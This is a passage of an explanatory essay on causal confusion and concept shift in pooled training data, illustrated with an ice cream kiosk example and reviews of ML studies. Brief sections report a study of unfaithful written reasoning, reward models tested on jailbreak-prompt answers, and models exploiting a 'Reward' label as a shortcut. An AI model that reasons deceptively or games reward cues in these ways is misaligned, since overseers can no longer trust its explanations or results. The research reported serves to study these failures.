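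Explanations also helped when rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. In one experiment, the rewarded object in every training episode had a unique colour, shape and texture. Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks to predict explanations that mentioned only the shape, and those networks later chose objects by shape. Networks trained on explanations about another feature chose by that feature instead. This supports the commenter's objection, because the explanations supplied information that the other data lacked. A wrong explanation could therefore teach a network to rely on the wrong feature.

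### Inferring a hidden fact from scattered documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer something that no single document states. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". One of these places was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't copy the location of a close neighbour.

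After training on about 5,000 distances for each of five places, GPT-3.5 correctly named the hidden city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food. It answered without access to the training documents and without writing out any reasoning, so it must have combined the distances during training and connected the result with the geography it had already learned.

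The task was easier in two ways than inferring the weather at the kiosks. Every document contained the code name, which worked like a domain label. The distances were also enough to identify the city, since only one place on the map fits them all, whereas the kiosk records fit many different climates equally well.

Another task left out the code names. In each run, Treutlein and colleagues chose two simple functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, from a list of five. Each training document contained three inputs with their outputs, all from one of the two functions. When they later asked GPT-3.5 to pick out the functions from a list, it did better than their baseline but poorly in absolute terms. Even without code names, grouping the examples partly revealed the hidden variable, because a model could usually tell from the first input and output in a document which function applied to the rest.

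GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models would probably do better still, though no model can recover information that its data lack.

### What a robust agent must know

If causal confusion makes a model fail in new conditions, a model that never fails should be free of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a precise version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent's *regret* is how much worse its decisions are than the best possible ones. If an agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The causal model becomes exact as regret falls to zero.

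The proof relies on finding the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must decide whether to open an ice cream kiosk, which is profitable only if at least 60% of passers-by would buy. We tell the agent that it will be sunny but that something will stop a certain share of would-be buyers from buying. If the agent opens when that share is below one third and stays closed when it is higher, it must be treating the normal purchase rate in the sun as 90%, because two thirds of 90% is 60%. We then repeat the test, adding that everyone will be given shorts. If the agent changes its decision at the same point, it treats shorts as irrelevant. With enough tests of this kind, we could reconstruct the whole causal model from the agent's decisions.

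The theorem supports Kirk and Krueger's view that a fully robust system needs causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that any particular kind of training will provide it. Richens and Everitt state that if an agent's training data do not identify the causal model, the agent cannot learn that model and so cannot be robust in their sense.

A model's success at ordinary tasks also doesn't show that it has a causal model. The theorem requires good decisions under changes to every relevant variable, including those the agent cannot see, although we may tell the agent what has changed. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent which only maximises its immediate reward can make the best choices without learning how its actions change the world.

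Even a perfectly robust agent might not reason with human concepts. The theorem shows that someone could work out a causal model from the agent's decisions, but not how the agent represents that model internally.

### Scale and causal confusion in video games

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that scale reduces causal confusion, in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. They collected more than 8,300 hours of people playing 3D video games and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate the players' keyboard and mouse actions, a method called behaviour cloning.

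They began with a much simpler test, based on a known example of causal confusion. A driver brakes whenever there is an obstacle, and a dashboard light shows whether the driver was braking a moment ago. Obstacles stay in view for a while, so the light predicts braking well without causing it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each obstacle lasts 10 frames of video and is followed by 30 clear frames. The light then matches the driver's action in 38 of every 40 frames, so a model that copies the light will predict the driver's actions with 95% accuracy. But if the model drives the car itself, starting with the light off, it will never brake.

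Yue and colleagues measured whether a network was more likely to brake when there was an obstacle and the light was off than when the light was on and there was no obstacle. Networks with more layers learned the right behaviour faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would have been enough.

In this test, the true cause, the obstacle, is visible. A model that uses it can predict every action, so ordinary training eventually favours the obstacle over the light. If the obstacle were outside the camera's view, the light would be the best predictor available, and more data would only confirm that. The test therefore shows that larger networks can get better at choosing a visible cause over a visible shortcut, but it doesn't test hidden causes.

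For the full games, Yue and colleagues studied a similar shortcut, in which a model repeats the player's recent actions and makes little use of the screen. They replaced about half of the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change gives a high "causality score". Scores generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with the smallest training set, which had about 30 million frames.

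This is good evidence that scale made the models depend more on the screen, but weaker evidence that they used the relevant parts of it, because a model that relied on an irrelevant part could also score highly. The scores even kept rising after models had begun to overfit, and Yue and colleagues advise reading them together with the error on new data.

They conclude that developers can reduce causal confusion by increasing the size and diversity of their data. The experiment varied only how much of one collection the models were trained on, so it can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of size. The full collection also wasn't purely passive, because in a little under 1% of it a person had taken over from a trained model that was stuck or behaving badly. This gave later models examples of how to recover from such mistakes.

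### The forecast in late 2026

As of December 2026, the leading language models often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. If Kirk and Krueger had predicted that AI in general would not become this capable, they would have been wrong.

Their forecast was about offline training, but developers no longer rely on that alone. After a model has learned to predict text, they have it write answers, run programs or carry out tasks, and train it further on feedback about the results, so that it can learn from the consequences of its own actions. Kirk and Krueger discussed this remedy in 2022. They suspected that some such training would be essential but left open whether it would be enough, and they suggested that a model might suddenly become much more capable if the training removed the confusion. The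 success of today's models is therefore compatible with their claim that offline training has a serious flaw, but it doesn't confirm the claim, because we don't know how well the same models would have done without the later training.

One author commented that a system with general human-level intelligence would almost by definition not be causally confused. This made the forecast harder to test, because if competence is taken as proof that a system isn't causally confused, no competent system could ever count as an example of causal confusion.

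Tests of causal reasoning could provide better evidence, but they are also vulnerable to shortcuts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) raises the concern that a model may get the right answer because the wording of a question gives it away. A survey, *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), calls for more work on interventions (what happens if somebody changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Such questions come closer to testing the forecast than questions about well-known causes, which a model can answer from memory.

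A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide either. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models to calculate (a − b) × c in a system where numbers start again from 0 after 37. The training examples first worked out a − b, then multiplied by c. For some values of c there is a shortcut. If c is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. Throughout training, the models relied less on the intermediate step when a shortcut was available. When c is 0, the shortcut still gives the right answer, but the written steps would mislead a reader about how the model reached it.

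The three parts of the forecast have fared differently. Models have become competent, with the help of training that the forecast did not cover. Treutlein and colleagues' results suggest that they also understand a fair amount, since GPT-3.5 could connect a meaningless code name with Paris and then with French food. Whether models reason with human concepts is still uncertain, because they could give good answers and plausible explanations without doing so.

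### Preference data from people with different aims

Feedback can also have a hidden cause. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. Developers train a *reward model* to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the person is, what instructions they had or what day it was.

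Their main example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college in the United States. Some answers explain the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. If 80% of users have high incomes and find this information useless, the reward model will learn to score these answers poorly, even though they matter a great deal to the other 20%.

A reward model usually turns scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that someone prefers a to b is

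e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which all pairs of answers are equally common, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. This measure, named after a voting system, is the average probability that an answer is preferred to another answer.

The result follows from how training adjusts the scores. If the model predicts too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's score reduces the loss, and if it predicts too many, lowering the score reduces it. Training therefore stops when each answer's predicted average wins match its real average. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted averages, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average wins. The theorem also includes a small penalty on extreme scores, which does not change the order.

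We can extend their example to three answers, with invented numbers for how much each group benefits:

| Answer | Benefit to low-income users | Benefit to high-income users |
|---|---|---|
| The Pell Grant | 20 | 1 |
| Writing essays | 2 | 3 |
| Visiting colleges | 1 | 2 |

If 20% of users have low incomes, the grant answer has the highest average benefit, at 4.8, compared with 2.8 for essays and 1.8 for visits. But it wins only 20% of its comparisons, so the reward model puts it last. The ranking changes with the mix of users:

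| Share of low-income users | Borda count, grant | Borda count, essays | Borda count, visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

As at the kiosks, the model learns a blend that depends on who supplied the data. When 60% of users have low incomes, the reward model ranks essays first, even though most people prefer the grant answer to either alternative. Essays rank first because everyone prefers them to college visits. If we removed the answer about visits from the data, the grant answer would rank first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers included.

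This gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. In the 60% case, low-income users could pretend to prefer visits over essays. The count for essays would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, and the grant answer would come first with 0.60.

More comparisons would not solve the problem, because they show which answer a person prefers but not by how much. If the grant answer were worth only 3 to low-income users instead of 20, everyone would make the same choices, but with 20% low-income users its average benefit would drop from 4.8 to 1.4, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone. The order inferred from comparisons does match the order of average benefits in some cases, for example if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every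 answer. They also note that the average is not always the better goal, since it can give a lot of weight to a few people with extreme preferences.

They tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In half of the comparisons people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. Pooling the two halves hides which aim each person had. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful answer:

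| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses the researchers' method, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The cautious version scores an answer by the bottom of its range, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by another gets a low score. This cut the rate of harmful choices by almost half and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The reduction depended on using the bottom of the range, because the same model gave the harmful answer the higher score 32.1% of the time when it used the average. All these figures are for reward models, which the researchers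 did not use to train chatbots.

The method can also reveal that something is missing from the data. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were pooled. Developers could infer from a drop like this that there was a hidden context, but not what it was. If they had recorded the aim behind each comparison, they could train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide for themselves how much weight to give each.

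## What this means for assembling training data

Recording the aim behind each comparison is one way to deal with a hidden cause. The kiosk owner has several options, and the table shows what each would predict for a person in shorts in the new town. That town supplied no training records and is sunny 10% of the time, and people there dress for the weather as they do elsewhere.

| What the owner does | Sunny town | Grey town | New town |
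|---|---|---|---|
| Merges equal numbers of records, without town names | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Adds the town's name to every record | 0.86 | 0.575 | No answer |
| Matches the pool to the grey town | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Records the weather | 0.90 or 0.25 | 0.90 or 0.25 | 0.90 or 0.25 |
| Correct figure if the weather is unknown | 0.86 | 0.575 | 0.45 |

A matched pool gives the right figure only for the town it matches. The owner can't build one for the new town, because every mixture of data from the two training towns gives a figure between 0.575 and 0.86, and the new town's figure is outside that range. Recording the weather works in all three towns, but the model then needs an input for whether it is sunny at every prediction. To order tubs for next month, the owner would also need to know the town's climate.

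To decide whether to hand out free shorts, the owner can assign shorts at random. Across the two training towns, 57.5% of people would buy ice cream with shorts and 57.5% without, so shorts have no effect. The owner could also record the weather and reach the same conclusion, because on sunny days people in shorts buy as often as people in other clothes. But that comparison is reliable only if the weather is the only confounder, whereas a randomised trial works even if the owner has never thought of the weather.

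### Attaching the source to each document

Developers of language models can test domain labels at large scale because every web page has a URL. *Steerable by Design* (2026) illustrates the idea with a mix of Wikipedia and Reddit text. A model trained without labels has to infer the source from the text so far, and its predictions average over the possible sources, just as the pooled purchase rate averages over towns. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can change what it infers, whereas a model that receives the source as an input doesn't need to infer it.

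Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's site name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without site names. Training without site names took 50% more text to match that 56.7%. Replacing each site name with a random string worked equally well, so the improvement came from marking which pages came from the same site.

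Labels seem to help only if they divide the data finely. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses sped up training but that quality scores and broad topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar speed-up from more precise quality scores. With either these scores or addresses, training on 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) matched ordinary training on 100 billion. Using both gave no lasting extra benefit. At least one released model uses the technique. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training text.

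These efficiency tests show that models learn faster from labelled text, but not that labelled text helps them perform better when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closer to testing concept shift in *MAPLE*, by using questions whose correct answer depends on the country, such as when the school year starts. They trained models on the same news articles, with or without labels giving each article's address, country and continent. At test time, they told every model which country a question was about, and counted how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries in a pair. With 3 billion parameters, the rate was 24.1% for the model trained with labels and 21.4% for the one trained without. With 1 billion, the rates were 7.8% and 6.0%.

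Labels in training added less than 3 points, and that gain is uncertain because Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model only once. Stating the country in the test mattered much more, because otherwise a model receives the same prompt for both countries and cannot change its answer. When they left a continent out of the training data, labels didn't make up for the missing text.

Evidence on robustness from images is more encouraging but limited. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) compares ways of adapting a vision model to satellite photographs and microscope images. A method guided only by metadata did better on unfamiliar kinds of data than three methods that used the task's labels.

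Training with labels can do harm if the labels are missing later. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, created 32 artificial grammars from five choices between two sets of rules. In the runs with labels, half of the training sequences stated some or all of the choices behind them. The test sequences stated none, and the models had to complete them grammatically:

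| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Three choices labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |

The models trained with three or more labels were much worse at working out the grammar from a short prompt, even though half of their training sequences had no labels. With longer prompts they caught up, and the model with three labels did slightly better than the one with none. Gao and colleagues saw a similar problem in a model that had site names throughout training. It averaged only 50.3% when tested without them, so they left the names out at the end of training. At the kiosks, one person's clothing is a very short prompt, so an owner who trains with town names should also supply them when using the model.

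Models can also learn to use a label as a shortcut. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models on multiple-choice questions in which "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option and "Reward: 0" beside the others. When they moved the high score to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without any scores, the same models still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" had the same effect, and telling the models to ignore the scores did not help.

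On a set of science questions, a model followed the misplaced score 95% of the time if the score had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if the score had been right for half of the questions. A web address is a much weaker clue to the right answer than a score beside it, so these figures don't show how often models wrongly rely on addresses.

Jia and Wu recommend moving or removing a label while keeping everything else the same. The kiosk owner could do this by swapping the towns' names. Predictions for people in shorts should then change by 29 points, because the towns differ by that much. A larger change would mean the model relies too heavily on the names.

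### Filling in what the records leave out

It is often too late to record a missing variable. Zeng and colleagues, whose census study covered 2,550 pairs of states for each task, tried using a language model's general knowledge instead. They wrote each person's record as sentences, used a language model to turn the text into 4,096 numbers, called an *embedding*, and trained a small neural network on those numbers.

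For each task, they looked at the 500 pairs with the worst concept shift. Compared with the same kind of network trained on the original records, embeddings raised the average score by 2.4 points for predicting income and 9.9 points for predicting who had moved house. For health insurance, they lowered it. (The score, called F1, takes account of both missed cases and false alarms.)

Embeddings are limited because they depend only on the recorded variables. The sentence "The person is wearing shorts" produces the same 4,096 numbers in both towns. An embedding can make better use of the information in a record, but it can't add information about the weather if the weather wasn't recorded.

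Outcomes from the new place add information. Further training on 32 labelled examples from the new state helped most where concept shift was worst. However, Zeng and colleagues used another 32 to choose the model's settings, so the method needs 64. Splitting the examples between training and choosing settings helped for health insurance and moving house. For income, using all 64 to choose the settings worked almost as well.

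The kiosk example suggests why so few examples can help. A purchase rate based on 32 people in shorts in the grey town would typically be off by about 9 percentage points, while the equal pool's prediction is off by almost 20. If the concept shift were small, the pool's many records would be more useful than a few local ones.

Zeng and colleagues also added a description of each state, taken from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4. Unlike a name, a description can help with predictions for a new place. If the owner had records from many towns and knew each town's share of sunny days, a model could learn how purchases vary with climate and make a reasonable prediction for a new town. The results with states were mixed. After the further training, Wikipedia's descriptions raised the average score for health insurance by 1.4 points, but both kinds of description made predictions about moving house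 worse.

Proxies can work without any outcomes from the new domain, but they may be expensive, for example if an expert has to inspect each drone. Rahiminasab and colleagues therefore use a method that selects the cases for which a proxy would be most informative. They also warn that if better proxies or more varied domains make the domains easier to tell apart but don't improve predictions in the new one, the proxy may be missing the part of the hidden cause that affects the outcome.

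### Matching and balancing

Ideally, the owner would match a pool to a new place on sunshine, but the records contain only clothing. The share of people in shorts can be the same in a sunny town as in a grey one, so matching on the recorded inputs can produce the wrong pool.

Balancing has a different aim, which is to break the link between the outcome and some other factor, such as the background of a picture. Suppose that half of the pictures in a collection show cows, half have a grassy background, and 45% show a cow on grass. If cows and grass were unrelated, only 25% would. Balancing gives each picture a weight of

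P(Y) × P(A) / P(Y, A)

where Y is the animal and A is the background. Cows on grass get a weight of 0.25/0.45, or 0.56, and the rarer cows on snow get 0.25/0.05, or 5. Developers can also achieve this by discarding pictures from the larger groups. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) notes that people recommend such methods because they are fast and have no settings to tune, which is a real advantage over IRM and V-REx.

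Whether balancing works depends on what causes what. In the earlier hospital example, illness causes a shadow on the X-ray in 80% of ill patients, and 10% of healthy patients have one too. Changing the number of healthy patients in the data doesn't change either figure, so a shadow always multiplies the odds of illness by 8. Anyone who knows a hospital's rate of illness can therefore calculate the correct probability there. At a new hospital where 15% of patients are ill, a patient with a shadow would have a 0.59 chance of being ill.

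The kiosks are different because buying ice cream doesn't cause people to wear shorts. Among buyers, 76% wear shorts in the sunny town and 48% in the grey one. Suppose the owner balances the records so that 57.5% of people buy in each town. In the balanced data, 72% of people in shorts buy in the sunny town and 75% in the grey one, but the true rates are 86% and 57.5%. Balancing has almost removed the concept shift from the data, although the weather still causes a real difference in sales between the towns.

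Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied this problem with causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what. They created tasks to fit four such graphs, trained models on balanced data and tested them on data without the unwanted link:

| Task and training data | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy without the link | Worst group without the link |
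|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with coloured noise, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits with coloured noise, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews with altered words, not balanced for the alteration | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews with altered words, balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second unwanted factor, balanced for the first | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits whose noise depends on both class and factor, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

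Balancing worked well for the simple digits, where the class determines the shape, much as illness causes a shadow. In the review task, the model predicted whether readers would find a review helpful, so the text influenced the outcome. This experiment is weak evidence that balancing reduces accuracy. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that it did because the score fell from 65.8% to 57.4%, but the 65.8% comes from data in which the altered words still helped the model predict. Without that link, the balanced model was more accurate, at 58.3% compared with 55.8%. Their theory still gives good reason to expect a loss of accuracy, and balancing changed the kiosk predictions for the same reason.

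In the digit task with a second unwanted factor, the position of a green cross also indicated the class, so balancing for the noise left the cross as a shortcut. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a similar case with chest X-rays, in which researchers resampled the data by sex to try to make a model equally accurate for men and women, but this didn't help. Later work found that the model was relying on chest drains and the wires of heart monitors, which were not equally common in men and women. Balancing the test data for drains and wires made accuracy equal.

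In the last digit task, the colour of the noise depended on both the class and the unwanted factor, so it still contained information about the class after balancing. Schrouff and colleagues suggest instead using a penalty during training to discourage the model's output from varying with the factor among examples of the same class. For the review task, they suggest a slightly different penalty and advise against balancing first because it can interfere with the penalty. Both choices require some idea of the causal graph.

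### Variety within sources and overlap between them

The number of sources is a poor guide to the quality of a collection. Xing and colleagues analysed the link between camera viewpoints and robot instructions when two laboratories merge their data, and their calculation also applies to more than two. If each of m laboratories has eight equally common instructions and eight equally common viewpoints, none shared with another laboratory, the viewpoint gives log₂(m) bits of information about the instruction. The normalised correlation rises from 0.25 for two laboratories to 0.57 for sixteen. It would be zero for any number of laboratories if they all used the same instructions and viewpoints in the same proportions.

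Variety within each source matters too, because a robot that can infer the task from the viewpoint does not need the instruction. If each laboratory uses only one instruction, this problem remains whether there are two laboratories or a hundred.

For collecting new data, Xing and colleagues recommend holding constant whatever is hard to vary and systematically varying the rest. They note that the developers of two leading robot systems, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided the big merged collection and used carefully controlled data. This fits their argument, but those systems may have succeeded for other reasons.

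Editing can create overlap in existing data. Xing and colleagues swapped objects between images from different sources, which lowered a robot policy's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. Such editing works only if people know which features should not matter.

If the cause is hidden, overlap in the recorded inputs is not enough. Both towns have people in shorts and people in other clothes, yet the pooled prediction is wrong in both. Overlap becomes useful again once the owner records the weather. If one town were always sunny and the other always cloudy, the owner could not separate the effect of the weather from the effect of any other difference between the towns.

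### Data from experiments and from acting

The number of people a randomised trial needs depends on the size of the effect being tested. In the equal pool, shorts appear to raise the chance of a sale by 39 points. If the owner assigned shorts to 100 people and other clothes to another 100, the difference between the groups would typically be within about 7 points of the truth, which is precise enough to rule out an effect that large. Detecting a true effect of 5 points would take about 3,000 people.

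Trial records need a label that distinguishes them from ordinary records, because how a record was collected can matter as much as where. If the owner merged equal numbers of the two, the purchase rate for people in shorts would be 0.67, which is wrong both for people who choose their own clothes (0.77) and for people who receive shorts at random (0.575).

If the effect of shorts depended on the weather, the owner would also need trials in several climates or a record of the weather.

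A model can also collect data by acting and observing the results, as language models now do in the later stages of training. The doctors' notes were misleading because the doctors had chosen the drug based on a test result that the model couldn't see. When a model chooses an action from its own inputs, only those inputs affect the choice. If it sometimes acts differently in the same situation, it can compare the results fairly, even without a formal trial. Some of its actions will be mistakes, which is acceptable when it is working on a computer program that it can run again, but not when it is treating a patient with pneumonia.

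### Checks before adding a source

An easy check is to compare how common the outcome is in the old and new sources. One of the 12 hospitals that Shen and colleagues studied had a death rate of 1.9%, while most of the others had rates between 5% and 10%. When the difference is this large, a model could use the hospital as a shortcut. Comparing outcomes among people with similar inputs is more informative, because it reveals concept shift directly. For the kiosks, this means comparing the purchase rates among people in shorts, 0.86 and 0.575, instead of the overall rates.

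Shen and colleagues trained models at one hospital and tested them at another, and found that differences in death rates between the hospitals did not predict how much accuracy the models lost. But they measured accuracy with AUC, which would not change if a model gave everyone at the test hospital twice the correct risk, so their result doesn't show that differences in death rates are harmless.

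Training a classifier to tell the sources apart is also worthwhile. If the classifier fails, a model trained on the merged data will have to average over any differences in P(Y|X). If it succeeds, the model can learn a separate answer for each source, but it can also take shortcuts. The classifier is only a rough guide to whether adding data will help. In Shen and colleagues' study, its score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC between hospitals, which explains about 9% of the variation.

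Training a small model on the new source alone and testing it on the old one is more informative. The test result had a correlation of 0.47 with the benefit of adding the new source's data, so it explained about 22% of the variation in that benefit. A simple model may be enough for this test, because logistic regression and a more complex decision-tree method gave mostly similar results for which hospitals' data transferred well (a correlation of 0.76).

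Even this leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the best test is to train the intended model with and without the new source. It helps to run this comparison twice, once with all the data and once with the total number of examples held constant. The second comparison shows whether any gain comes from the new source or just from having more examples.

The results should include a separate score for each group, such as ill patients at each hospital, because an average can rise while a small group does much worse. Small groups also need enough test cases. With 20 patients, a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 10 points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

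Finally, the test should include a domain that supplied no training data, though the result will depend on which domain is chosen. If the owner tested the equal pool on a town that is sunny half the time, the prediction of 0.77 would be right and the pool would seem to solve the problem. In the town that is sunny 10% of the time, the same prediction would be 32 points too high.
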